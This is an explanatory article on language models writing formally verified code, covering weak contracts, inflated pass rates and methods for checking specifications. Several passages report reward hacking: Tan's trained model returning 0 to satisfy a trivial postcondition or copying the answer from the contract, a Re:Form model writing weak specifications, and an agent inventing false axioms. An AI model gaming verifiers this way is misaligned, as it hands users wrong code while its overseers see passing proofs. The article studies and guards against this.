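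Finally, a model may derive the contract from code that is already wrong. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but the program tests for `total > 50`. If the model writes the contract by describing the code, the contract will grant free delivery only to orders over 50 euros. The proof is easy, but a customer who spends exactly 50 euros still pays for delivery. Allowed is a copy of Produced here, so the proof provides no independent check.

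Older tools that infer specifications from a program's runs have this problem by design, since they can only describe what the program did. Lahiri argues that language models can do better because they can also work from a description of what the program is for. In one experiment he cites, postconditions that models wrote from such descriptions caught only about one in eight of the real bugs in a collection of Java projects, but these included some that a well-known inference tool had missed.

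The overall rate of faulty contracts is hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues checked whether each accepted contract was vacuous, ran it against test cases and tried to prove it equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. But a failed proof of equivalence doesn't show that two contracts differ, and more than half of the contracts that failed any check failed only that one. Around 24% of the accepted contracts failed a test case or were provably vacuous, which is stronger evidence of a fault. Most of the models tested were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

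The reference contracts weren't always right either. For a function that finds the minimum of an array, the reference omitted the requirement that the result be in the array. According to a comment in the file, the requirement was lost in translation from Dafny. All eleven accepted contracts from the models included it and failed the comparison with the reference. When Wang and colleagues added the requirement to the reference, they could prove ten of the eleven equivalent.

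### What a 99% pass rate can hide

A pipeline can have a nearly perfect verification rate because it gives the verifier almost nothing to prove. Vempaty and colleagues found an example when they reproduced a 2025 system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues ran the system with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, with ten samples per problem, and measured the results at three levels.

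| Level | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dafny accepts the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| 2. The accepted program has a postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| 3. A postcondition refers to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The percentages for levels 2 and 3 are shares of the accepted programs. Level 3 requires at least one `ensures` clause to mention a function or predicate (a function that returns true or false) from a separate specification file. A simple program can check this in under 10 milliseconds.

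Opus was following its instructions. The example in the original prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied word for word, has a list of test cases and a method with no postcondition. Dafny assumes during verification that the test cases hold and checks them only when the program runs. It proves only that the method halts, avoids invalid operations and so on. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the use of the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness rather than the system itself.

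On HumanEval, 92.6% of all samples still passed the standard tests, but this reflects the model's programming skill, and the proofs contributed little. Only 77.4% (1,270 of 1,640) passed a stricter set of tests. Dafny had accepted 1,625 of the samples, so at least 355 accepted programs failed the stricter tests.

The 1.9% is easy to misread because, as Vempaty and colleagues warn, a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. The correct contract for `Maximum` would fail their check because it states its two conditions directly, without naming a predicate. A contract that refers to a predicate that is always true would pass. The 5.3% at level 2 is better evidence that the proofs establish little, because the other 94.7% of accepted programs had no postcondition at all.

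They had introduced the check for their own seven-agent pipeline after an audit found that about 27% of the pipeline's verified components failed it. One component's code returned 0, which satisfied its postcondition, `result >= 0`, while a proper specification went unused in another file. The finished pipeline accepts a component only if it passes the check.

This didn't remove the problem. On one set of Rust problems, 124 of the pipeline's 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode part of VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 verified programs (14.82%) failed. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, but Vempaty and colleagues note that the translation into Rust, the code around the program or the tests themselves could also be responsible. They did not sort the failures by cause.

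Passing the tests doesn't show that the contract is right either. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 also had a contract that passed the benchmark's checks. In the other 781 cases, the code seems to work, but the contract could mislead a user who relied on it to know what the code does.

### Training a model against weak contracts

Verifiers are attractive for reinforcement learning because they can score millions of programs without human help. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. But the verifier's score measures whether a program is in Allowed, so training makes the model better at writing programs that are in Allowed.

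For his MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way. He used 618 Dafny tasks derived from programming problems and kept another 265 for evaluation. A program scored 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. It also scored 0 if the model changed the contract or switched off verification.

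The average score on the evaluation tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, which Tan reports as a rise in "verified reward" from 2.2% to 58.1%. Partial credit inflates the 58.1% figure only slightly, since at least 53% of the programs must have passed verification to produce that average.

Tan then read some of the programs. In a task called "Cowbell Packing", the only postcondition was that the result is at least 0, and the model had learned to write `result := 0;`. In a task about the area of a farm, the contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, and the model called that function, which the file already defined in full.

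Tan classes both as specification hacking. The first program is useless to anyone who wanted the problem solved. The second gives the right answer if the formula is right, so a user would have no reason to complain, but the task becomes worthless as practice in writing algorithms. Tan examined the outputs for only five evaluation tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from either trick.

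The model in Tan's experiment had not broken any rules. The contracts were intact and the proofs were valid, so no check on the model's conduct would have revealed a fault. CryptoProver's agent, by contrast, had invented false axioms, which a mechanical check can detect.

He responded by improving the tasks. He had Claude Opus 4.5 rate tasks from the whole Dafny part of Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark and kept those with faithful, nontrivial contracts that didn't give away too much of the answer. He kept 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the source he had used at first.

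Training the same small model on the filtered tasks was much less successful. Its average score peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Tan then switched to a larger, 30-billion-parameter model and let it make up to four attempts, showing it Dafny's error messages after each failure. It ended up verifying 31.1% of the evaluation tasks.

The thesis summarises this as an increase in the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the two numbers are less comparable than this suggests. Tan cautions that the model, the number of attempts and the scoring all changed at once. The 9.7% also includes partial credit, and a model whose programs all compiled but never verified would score 10%. A fairer baseline is the larger model's rate before training, which was 5.4% with the same four attempts. By that comparison, training on better contracts improved the pass rate.

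### Why optimisation makes a weak contract worse

A weak contract does limited harm when a competent programmer is trying to solve the real problem. The contract for finding a maximum allows a program that returns 0, but a programmer trying to find the maximum wouldn't write it. The proof still catches honest mistakes that violate the contract.

Training on the verifier's verdict removes this protection, because every program in Allowed gets the same score. The trivial programs are also the easiest to produce. A correct `Maximum` needs a loop and three invariants, any of which the model can get wrong, while `m := 0;` needs no invariants.

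This can take effect quickly under Tan's training method, which compares eight attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the average of the eight scores, divided by their standard deviation. Suppose seven attempts are serious programs that compile but don't verify, and the eighth returns 0 and passes. The serious programs score 0.1 each and the trivial one scores 1, so the average is about 0.21. The trivial program has an advantage of about 2.6, and each serious program has one of about −0.4. The update makes the trivial program more likely and the serious ones less likely, even if one of them needed only one more invariant to verify.

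Good contracts, by contrast, can leave the model with little to learn from. If all eight attempts fail in the same way, they get equal scores and none is favoured. When each attempt has a 1% chance of verifying, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a success. This helps explain why the scores fell after Tan filtered the tasks, and why easy, badly specified tasks can dominate early training.

The same thing can happen when the model writes the contract. *Re:Form* (2025) describes training a model to write Dafny specifications for existing code, with a reward whenever the code met them. The model learned to write weak specifications that were trivial to verify, so the researchers had to add a separate reward for logically stronger ones.

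Retrying has a similar effect without any training. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a 1% chance of producing a correct program with a proof, and a 1% chance of producing a wrong program that a weak contract accepts. With a single attempt, the user gets a verified but wrong program 1% of the time. With up to 100 attempts, stopping at the first one that passes, this happens about 43% of the time. On an easier problem, where each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct and the same 1% chance of being wrong but accepted, the figure stays below 2% however many attempts the model makes. A gap in the contract is therefore most likely to give users a wrong program on hard problems, where they have the most reason to want a proof.

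## How can a model-written specification be checked against what was intended?

Answers already known to be right or wrong can expose a faulty contract before anyone writes a program for it. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues give an example. A function takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and should return true if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. A model writes the postcondition below, shown with shorter names, in which `s` is the list and `ret` is the function's answer:

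```
not ret or any(abs(x - y) < threshold
               for x in s for y in s if x != y)
```

The postcondition holds if the answer is false or if the list contains two numbers x and y that are close enough. The condition `x != y` is presumably there to avoid comparing a number with itself, but because it compares values rather than positions, it also skips two equal numbers at different positions. The table shows the results for a threshold of 0.5.

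| List | Proposed answer | Is the answer right? | Does the postcondition accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1] | true | yes | no |
| [1.0, 1.1] | true | yes | yes |
| [1.0, 1.1] | false | no | yes |
| [1.0, 2.0] | false | yes | yes |
| [1.0, 2.0] | true | no | no |

The two 1s in the first list have a distance of 0, so the right answer is true. The postcondition rejects that answer, so it is not sound. It also accepts "false" for [1.0, 1.1], so it is not complete. It accepts "false" for every list, so a program that always returned false would pass verification. The other three rows don't expose these faults, so it matters which examples the tester picks.

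The errors are independent, and fixing one leaves the other in place. This version fixes both:

```
ret == any(abs(s[j] - s[i]) < threshold
           for i in range(len(s)) for j in range(i))
```

Here i and j are positions, and j is always the smaller one. The `ret ==` at the start requires the answer to be true exactly when a close pair exists.

### Running a contract on right and wrong answers

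The same test works for any postcondition, although passing it proves neither soundness nor completeness, since the next example might fail.

Python can run the postcondition above directly, but many contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean contain statements about infinitely many values, which no computer can check one by one. One solution is to turn each test case into a small theorem and have the verifier try to prove it. As *AuXSpec* points out, such a theorem can be hard to prove, and if the proof fails, the test is undecided.

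Xie and colleagues' tool, Post2Exe, translates a Verus postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that can check a proposed answer. It could translate 85% of the postconditions in VeriContest, and people reviewed the rest.

To find weak contracts, the researchers needed many plausible wrong outputs. They had a model write five flawed versions of each program, used a mutation tool to make small changes to the correct code, and collected the wrong outputs. When there were too few, they altered correct outputs directly. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs.

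The process exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, about 6% of the benchmark, even though experts had already reviewed the specifications for completeness. One was for a function that finds the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition didn't require each position to be −1 or at least 0, so it accepted [−9, −8].

Xie and colleagues had stronger evidence than tests that their contracts accept right answers. The online judges of LeetCode and Codeforces had accepted their reference programs, and Verus had proved that each program meets its contract, so the contract accepts the reference program's answer for every valid input. This establishes soundness if there is only one right answer, but if there are several, the contract could still reject the others. For example, if a problem allows any position of the largest element,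 a contract that demands the first position would still pass this check if the reference program happened to return the first one.

### Scoring a contract by the bugs it catches

Researchers can also use wrong answers to measure how strong a contract is. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) collected buggy programs for each problem and ran them on test inputs. A postcondition's score is the share of these programs for which it rejects at least one answer.

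Suppose someone has corrected the threshold postcondition to compare positions but left `not ret or` at the start, and it is tested on three buggy programs: one always returns false, one compares only neighbouring numbers, and one uses "at most" where it should use "less than". The third wrongly returns true for [1.0, 1.5] with a threshold of 0.5, and the postcondition rejects this. The other two err only by returning false, which the postcondition always accepts. The postcondition therefore catches one program in three, for a score of 1/3. Replacing `not ret or` with `ret ==` would let it catch all three.

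Endres and colleagues used 164 Python problems, with a median of 55 buggy programs per problem. GPT-3.5 wrote these programs, some as failed attempts at a correct solution and others with a deliberate error. The table shows the results for postconditions that GPT-4 wrote from the description alone.

| Prompt | Postconditions that accept all right answers in the tests | Average share of bugs that those postconditions catch |
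|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63% | 85% |
| Asks for only one aspect of the behaviour | 77% | 52% |

The second prompt produced more sound postconditions, but they caught far fewer bugs, so a high soundness rate is not much use by itself. The most common kind of condition checked only the type of the result, such as whether it is a whole number. On average, postconditions with such a check caught 14% of the bugs from honest attempts, compared with 82% for postconditions that required part of the result to equal a formula.

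Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4, but the same scoring method works for any model. The scores depend on which bugs are in the test set. Postconditions caught a smaller share of the unintentional bugs than of the whole collection, so a test set full of planted bugs makes contracts look stronger than they are. A contract with a perfect score rules out every bug in the collection, but it may miss others.

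### Proving that two contracts are equivalent

A proof can show that two contracts agree on every input. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to grade models on 161 programming problems in Lean. People wrote a reference contract for each problem, which took 25 minutes on average, plus 15 minutes for a colleague's review. The model must write its own contract from the English description, without seeing the reference, and prove that the two are equivalent. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference contract. In the original evaluation, no method solved more than one of the 161 problems.

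*VERINA* raises the objection that a developer who already has a correct contract doesn't need a second one. The method is therefore better suited to grading models than to checking a contract for a user. It also works only if the reference contracts are correct.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran CLEVER with coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They concluded that 80 of the 161 reference contracts were arguably wrong, and Thakur and colleagues accepted every finding.

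In 48 of the 80, the mistake was in translating the idea into Lean. Fifteen contracts used "and" where they needed "if ... then". For example, a contract for the maximum should require that if the list is not empty, then m is its largest element. With "and", it requires the list to be non-empty and m to be its largest element. No answer satisfies this for an empty list, so no program can meet the contract on all inputs.

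Even with a sound reference, a good contract can fail the check. Over two runs, Claude wrote a defensible contract for 77 of the 80 problems with sound references, but proved only 61 equivalent to the reference. The agents themselves judged which contracts were defensible, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements. Equivalence often failed because the description allowed several readings and Claude had picked a different one from the reference, typically about unusual inputs. Difficulty with the proofs was rarely the cause.

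The check can also pass two contracts that have nothing in common. CLEVER asks for a proof that every program f satisfies

(f meets P on all inputs) ↔ (f meets Q on all inputs)

where P and Q are the two contracts. If no program can meet either contract, both sides are false for every f, so the statement is true. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the contracts separately on each input, or requiring a program that meets each one.

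Despite these flaws, comparing contracts was a good way to find errors. When the agents instead tried to prove programs correct against the references, they noticed only about half of the faulty references. For most of the others, they completed the proof against the faulty contract, more often when the fault had weakened it. Earlier work that tested the contracts automatically had flagged only 18 of the 161. So it can be worth having two contracts written separately and investigating where they disagree, even if nobody knows which is right.

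### Comparing the contract with the code and the description

There is usually no reference contract, but there is a description and often some code. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checks whether the description, contract and code agree. In five of the six checks, GPT-4 reconstructs one of the three from another, and Clover compares the result with the original.

| Pair | Checks |
|---|---|
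| Code and contract | Dafny must prove that the code meets the contract. GPT-4 also writes new code from the contract alone, which must give the same outputs on test inputs. |
| Contract and description | GPT-4 writes a new contract from the description, and Dafny must prove it equivalent to the original. GPT-4 also describes the contract in words, and a separate call to GPT-4 compares the two descriptions. |
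| Code and description | GPT-4 writes new code from the description, which must give the same outputs. It also describes the code in words, and again a separate call compares the descriptions. |

Suppose the contract for `Maximum` lacks the clause `m in s`. Dafny still accepts the correct code. GPT-4 may well write code that gives the right outputs from this contract too, since the remaining clause suggests that the maximum is wanted. But a new contract written from the description will probably include the missing clause, and then Dafny cannot prove that the two contracts are equivalent. Clover then rejects the example because it requires every check to pass.

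On a set of textbook Dafny programs, Clover accepted 87% of the correct examples and none of the deliberately wrong ones. It also found six incorrect programs in a separate, human-written set. The textbook examples are easy by current standards, since the IDS system of Agarwal and colleagues can write verified code for all 62 of them. It isn't clear how many wrong contracts Clover would accept on larger programs.

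Clover assumes that the description is precise. If the description is ambiguous, the model can misinterpret it the same way each time, and then all six checks pass.

### Proving what should follow from the contract

A reviewer can also test a contract without a second version of it by listing facts that should follow from it and using the verifier to try to prove them. For the threshold function, one such fact is that the contract permits only one answer for each list. The original postcondition fails this check because it permits both true and false for [1.0, 1.1].

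Another property is that the answer must be true for any list containing the same number twice, as long as the threshold is positive. Checking this exposes the confusion of values with positions. A third property is that the order of the numbers doesn't matter. The faulty postcondition also satisfies this, so proving it doesn't expose the mistake.

Ho and colleagues did something similar for SymCrypt. They copied the loops of a published standard into their specification and separately proved that the loops have the intended mathematical property. Unlike tests, such proofs cover every input, but the reviewer still has to think of the right facts to prove. A failed proof is also ambiguous, since the fact may be false or just too hard for the solver to prove.

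### Asking the user

Some questions have no answer in the description. As mentioned above, "remove duplicates" can mean keeping one copy of each repeated number or keeping none. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading, which Endres and colleagues use as an example:

```
keep one copy:   len(set(numbers)) == len(set(result))
keep none:       all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in result)
```

A user who can't read either postcondition can still say whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. The first postcondition accepts only [1, 2, 3, 4] and the second accepts only [1, 3, 4], so the answer shows which postcondition matches what the user intended. The list [1, 2, 3] wouldn't distinguish them because it has no duplicates.

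The answer doesn't make the chosen contract complete. The second postcondition also accepts the empty list. The first accepts [7, 8, 9, 10], because it only compares the number of distinct values. To find these gaps, the tool would also have to show the user strange results that the contract allows and ask whether they are acceptable.

With TiCoder, a research tool that Lahiri helped to develop, users answer questions of this kind while a model writes code. The tool shows them a test, they say whether its expected output is right, and it drops candidate programs that conflict with their answer. Lahiri more broadly proposes intent formalisation, in which models help people turn their requests into tests, assertions and formal contracts. TiCoder chooses between programs, not contracts, so its results don't show how many faulty contracts users would catch. The approach still looks promising,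 because programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment seldom used examples to look for errors on their own.

The user can only choose between readings that the model generates. Sosso and colleagues gave Claude 24 problems on which its contract had not matched a sound reference, and asked for every admissible reading of each description. Claude could write up to four contracts per problem, and at least one matched the reference in only 9 of the 24.

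Another option is to translate the contract back into ordinary language and let the user compare it with the request, but the translation can hide the mistake it should reveal. A fair translation of the threshold postcondition might be "if the answer is true, two different numbers are closer than the threshold". A reader could easily take "different numbers" to include two 1s at different positions, and overlook that the sentence requires nothing when the answer is false. The model doing the translation should also not be given the original request, or it may repeat the request instead of describing the contract. Explanations did not make the Python programmers more accurate, so there is no measured gain for human readers.

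### What review and proof each find in AuXSpec

*AuXSpec*, a system for training models to write Lean contracts, combines tests, proofs and human review. Each postcondition has two versions, one suited to reading and proving and one that Lean can run on test cases. Once Lean has checked a proof that both versions accept the same answers for every valid input, the test results apply to both.

Models wrote such contracts for 3,037 LeetCode problems. When the researchers tried to prove the theorems, they found errors in 31 problems that had passed every test and the reviews by other models. Most of these errors were in the version that never runs.

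One of the researchers also reviewed 300 of the problems without help from a model. Of these, 14 had errors in the specification. Review alone found nine, attempted proofs alone found two, and both methods found the other three.

In the nine cases that only the review caught, a valid proof already showed that the two versions agreed, but both contained the same misunderstanding of the problem.

One of the two errors that the reviewer missed was in a statement of this form:

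```
∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B
```

Lean groups this as `(i < n → A) ↔ B`, whereas a reader would expect it to mean that A and B are equivalent for every i below n. If i is out of range (n or more), the part in brackets is automatically true, so B must be true too. The postcondition therefore rejected every answer, though it looked sensible. In the other missed error, the runnable version compared distances as floating-point numbers, and Lean's axioms were not enough to prove or disprove the theorem.

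Fourteen errors and one reviewer are too few to estimate how often each method succeeds. The split still makes sense, because a proof can detect that two formal statements differ, but someone has to compare them with the request to find a mistake they share.

The researchers also used the tests as a reward for training. A contract that accepts everything fails the tests that contain wrong answers and loses most of the reward, which avoids the main problem in Tan's experiment. On Verina, which scores contracts with its own tests, the first-attempt score of a model with 27 billion parameters rose from 7.2% to 84.5%.

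Two of the researchers then checked 100 contracts that had passed the automatic checks and found errors in ten. In all ten, the precondition lacked a restriction on the inputs, such as a guarantee that the result fits in 32 bits. This is the less dangerous kind of error. The program must handle more inputs, which may make the contract impossible to satisfy but doesn't allow an incorrect program to pass.

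### When one model writes everything

All of these checks are weaker if the same model supplies both the contract and the evidence for it. Suppose a model misreads "any two numbers" as two different values. It writes `x != y` in the postcondition, adds a test that expects false for [1, 1], and explains that the function looks for two distinct numbers. Because all three share the misreading, the contract passes the test and matches the explanation, and a program that also ignores pairs of equal numbers can be proved correct.

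Evidence from outside the model avoids this circularity. AuXSpec took its correct answers from existing solutions to the LeetCode problems and finalized the test cases before any model wrote a contract. A company replacing an old program can compare answers with that program, as some of the Dafny developers did. For new software, the user can work out a few answers by hand, preferably including some for unusual inputs such as repeated numbers or an empty list. The model must not be able to change these answers later.

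Checking with a second model adds some independence. In the CLEVER audit, GPT-5.4 flagged the reference as faulty in 76 of the 81 problems with a faulty contract or supporting definition, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 62. Between them, they wrongly flagged only eight of the 80 sound references. Both did much better than the Python programmers, although the tasks were different and the agents could run Lean. The list of 81 faults came from Claude's findings, which people then confirmed, so the other models were not penalized for missing faults that Claude also missed.

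Different models can still make the same mistake. In a few cases, an agent proved its contract equivalent to a faulty reference because it had made the same error as the people who wrote the reference.

Tests hidden from the model are another outside check. Vempaty and colleagues used them to find verified programs that gave wrong answers. But if a hidden test requires true for [1, 1] and the contract requires false, someone still has to ask the user whether two equal numbers count as close.

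## Does the contract cover termination, cost and side effects?

A contract that accepts exactly the intended answers can still allow a program that never returns one. A postcondition describes only what must hold when a call returns, so an endless loop satisfies every postcondition.

Hoare's rule for loops gives the same result. If a loop's condition is always true and its body does nothing, we can choose "true" as the invariant, since each pass preserves it. The rule then lets us conclude that the condition is false once the loop has stopped. This contradicts the condition always being true, and any postcondition follows from a contradiction.

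Dafny accepts the method below, which has the same contract as the `Maximum` method above except for one added line:

```
method Maximum(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= m
  decreases *
{
  m := 0;
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

The two `decreases *` lines switch off the check that the method ends. Without them, Dafny rejects it.

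Partial correctness means that if the precondition holds and the program finishes, the postcondition holds. Total correctness also requires the program to finish whenever the precondition holds.

In Lean, the difference can come down to a few symbols. Suppose a function f returns `ok r` when it succeeds with the result r, and Q is the postcondition:

```
partial:  ∀ r, f x = ok r → Q r
total:    ∃ r, f x = ok r ∧ Q r
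```

The first line means that every result of f is right, which is also true if f has no results. The second means that f has a result and that it is right. Serbanuta and colleagues proved theorems of the second kind. Their verifier for Rust treats an arithmetic overflow or a broken postcondition as an error, and each theorem states that every valid input produces a result. A reviewer has to check which of the two forms a theorem has.

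### A measure that falls with every pass

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so verifiers rely on a termination measure, usually a non-negative whole number that falls with every pass through a loop. Such a number can't fall for ever, so the loop must end.

One of the reference programs that Xie and colleagues wrote for VeriContest uses binary search. A version of its loop in Dafny looks like this:

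```
while lo < hi
  invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= |s|
  invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < lo ==> s[k] < t
  invariant forall k :: hi <= k < |s| ==> s[k] >= t
  decreases hi - lo
{
  var mid := lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
  if s[mid] < t { lo := mid + 1; } else { hi := mid; }
}
```

The loop searches for the first element of the sorted list s that is at least t. At the start, lo is 0 and hi is the length of the list. For the list [2, 5, 7, 9] and t = 7, the first pass checks position 2, which holds 7, and sets hi to 2. The second pass checks position 1, which holds 5, and sets lo to 2. Now lo equals hi, so the answer is position 2.

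The measure is hi − lo, which was 4, then 2, then 0 in this example. It falls on every pass because mid is always at least lo and less than hi, so setting lo to mid + 1 raises lo, and setting hi to mid lowers hi. The first invariant keeps lo from passing hi, so the measure never becomes negative.

Suppose a model writes `lo := mid` instead of `lo := mid + 1`. For the list [2, 5] and t = 7, the first pass sets lo to 1. Every later pass checks position 1 and sets lo to 1 again, so the loop never ends. All three invariants stay true and the proof of the postcondition still works, so the mistake shows up only when the measure is checked.

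A termination measure is part of the proof, so reviewers can skip it. They do need to look for places where the writer has opted out of the termination check.

| Language | Default | How a writer can opt out |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Every loop and recursive method needs a measure, which Dafny often guesses | `decreases *` |
| Verus | Recent versions require a measure for every loop and recursive function | The attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` |
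| Lean | Every recursive function needs a proof that it ends, which Lean often finds by itself | `partial` |

Dafny inferred the termination measure |s| − n for the original `Maximum`. Opting out of the termination check is easy to spot, because `decreases *` has to appear in the header of the method and of every method that calls it. If people lock the whole header along with the contract, a model can't add `decreases *`.

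Lean's `partial` keyword hides a function's definition from proofs, so the model can no longer prove that the function meets its contract. A newer keyword, `partial_fixpoint`, keeps the definition available. Zhao and colleagues told the models in their benchmark not to use `partial`. In Verus, they banned all of the verifier's special attributes, including the one that opts out of termination checking.

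Recursive functions inside a contract need measures too, so that the verifier doesn't accept contradictory definitions. If it accepted f(x) = f(x) + 1, it could subtract f(x) from both sides to get 0 = 1, and then prove anything. Dafny therefore doesn't allow `decreases *` on functions. Serbanuta and colleagues' contract for reversing the digits of a number uses a recursive function that removes one digit per call, and the function's measure is the number that remains.

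### Programs that should run for ever

A web server's main loop is meant to run forever, so its writer has to opt out of the termination check. A postcondition on the loop is useless because the program never reaches it.

An invariant can still express a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, such as a server sending one user's files to another. But a server that ignores every request satisfies this property. Agarwal and colleagues had to guard against this problem, so their system rejected key-value stores that never answered.

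A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every request eventually gets a reply. In the temporal logic that Greenman and colleagues studied, one can write this as

□(request → ◇reply)

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually".

The proof can again use a measure, in this case the number of requests ahead of yours. If the server always handles the oldest waiting request first, that number falls by one each time the server finishes a request, so your turn will come as long as handling a single request always terminates. If the server handles the newest request first, a steady stream of new ones can keep yours waiting forever, even though the code for each request is correct and always terminates.

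Such a proof also needs assumptions about the outside world, for example that the operating system keeps giving the server time to run. And "eventually" sets no deadline, so a reply after a hundred years would count. A requirement to reply within 1,000 steps is more useful, though harder to meet.

Preconditions and postconditions describe a single call, so a liveness property needs a separate theorem about the whole sequence of states the server passes through. In 2015, the IronFleet project at Microsoft Research proved such theorems in Dafny for two distributed systems. The benchmarks of Xie and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues don't test whether models can prove theorems like these, because their programs take an input and return an answer.

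### Two duplicate checks with the same contract

A program can be certain to finish and still be far too slow. A program that sorts a list by trying rearrangements has a valid termination measure, the number of rearrangements left, but sorting 20 different numbers could take 77 years at a billion rearrangements per second.

Less extreme cases are harder to notice. This contract is for a method that finds out whether a list contains any number twice:

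```
method HasDuplicate(s: seq<int>) returns (d: bool)
  ensures d <==> exists i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| && s[i] == s[j]
```

One program compares every pair of elements. Another sorts a copy of the list, which puts equal numbers next to each other, and then compares neighbours. Both meet the contract. The table shows how many comparisons each program needs for a list without duplicates, assuming the second uses merge sort.

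| Length of the list | Comparing every pair | Sorting first, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | about 20 million |

At a billion comparisons per second, the first program takes half a millisecond for the shorter list, so a small test wouldn't reveal a problem. For the longer list it takes more than eight minutes, while the second program takes about 20 milliseconds.

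A termination measure gives only a rough limit on the number of passes. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a program that searches a sorted list one element at a time. It finds the same position as the binary search above, and both programs use the distance between two positions as their measure. In a list of a million elements, that measure starts at a million for both, but the one-at-a-time search may need a million passes, while binary search needs at most 20.

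### Counting steps in the proof

A contract can limit the number of steps if the program counts them. The counter can be a ghost variable, which exists only in the proof, so it doesn't slow down the program:

```
method HasDuplicate(s: seq<int>) returns (d: bool, ghost steps: nat)
  ensures d <==> exists i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| && s[i] == s[j]
  ensures steps <= |s| * |s|
```

The code adds 1 to `steps` whenever it compares two elements. If the first program compares each element with all the earlier ones, it has made 0 + 1 + ... + (i − 1) = i(i − 1)/2 comparisons by the time it reaches position i. This is the invariant. At the end, i is the length of the list, so the total is below the limit.

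People can rule out the slow program by tightening the limit to |s| × (L + 1), where L is the base-2 logarithm of the length, rounded up. For 1,000 elements this allows 11,000 steps, while the program that compares every pair takes 499,500. The program that sorts first stays within the limit for every length. The reader has one more definition to check, because Dafny has no built-in logarithm for whole numbers.

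The weakness is that the verifier checks the counter, not the work. Suppose a model writes a loop with this body:

```
if s[i] in s[..i] { d := true; }
steps := steps + 1;
i := i + 1;
```

The first line checks whether the element at position i also occurs earlier in the list. `in` does this by going through the earlier elements one by one, so the program is as slow as comparing every pair. But the check looks like one operation and adds only 1 to the counter, so the program easily meets the tighter limit. A reviewer would have to read the code to catch this. It would be better to have a tool insert the counting and add a fixed amount for each basic operation.

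Even an accurate count doesn't give the running time in seconds. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so comparing two very long ones takes longer than comparing two short ones. The compiler, the processor's cache and other programs on the same machine also affect the running time. Memory needs a separate counter. For example, the fast duplicate check keeps a second copy of the list, while the slow one needs almost no extra memory. An upper limit on running time still allows it to vary with a secret input, and that variation can reveal the secret.

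Models can write proofs of this kind. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 and other models designed evolutionary algorithms, which search for good solutions through random changes, and proved bounds on their running time. Lean checked every proof. The proofs use a potential, which resembles a termination measure but only has to fall on average. If a potential starts at 100 and falls by at least 0.5 per step on average, it takes at most 200 steps on average to reach 0. Bounds like this normally count the candidate solutions that the algorithm tries, so they have the same limits as other step counts.

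### Checking speed outside the proof

Benchmark developers mostly leave speed out of the contract and check it in other ways. For example, the online judges that accepted VeriContest's reference programs also enforce time and memory limits. This tests speed only on the judges' own inputs, so it doesn't prove that the programs run fast enough on others.

Other systems have a language model judge the code. In Maestro, Li and colleagues' judge rejects programs that miss the required complexity, meaning how quickly the number of steps grows as the input grows. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, Dafny accepted Gemini-3 Flash's programs for 43 of the 77 tasks, and a judge that checks for the requested algorithm then rejected 12 of those 43.

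The judge also rejects cheating, so those 12 may not all be slow programs. But Zhao and colleagues describe one kind of failure that does affect speed. Union-find is a data structure that uses pointers between items to record which ones belong to the same group. Finding an item's group means following a chain of pointers, and the standard version shortens the chain along the way (path compression). Some models left this step out, so later searches may have to follow much longer chains.

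*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter rule. Its models write programs with loops inside Lean, and each loop needs a termination measure. In the parts of the program that affect its running time, the models may use only basic constant-time operations. A call that searches a whole list, like `in` above, would break the rule. Another language model judges whether programs follow the rule, so compliance is not proved.

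The rule's main purpose was to stop models from copying the answer out of the contract, as Tan's model did in the farm task. Under the rule, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.1% of the tasks in Verina, including some where it proved that no program could meet the contract.

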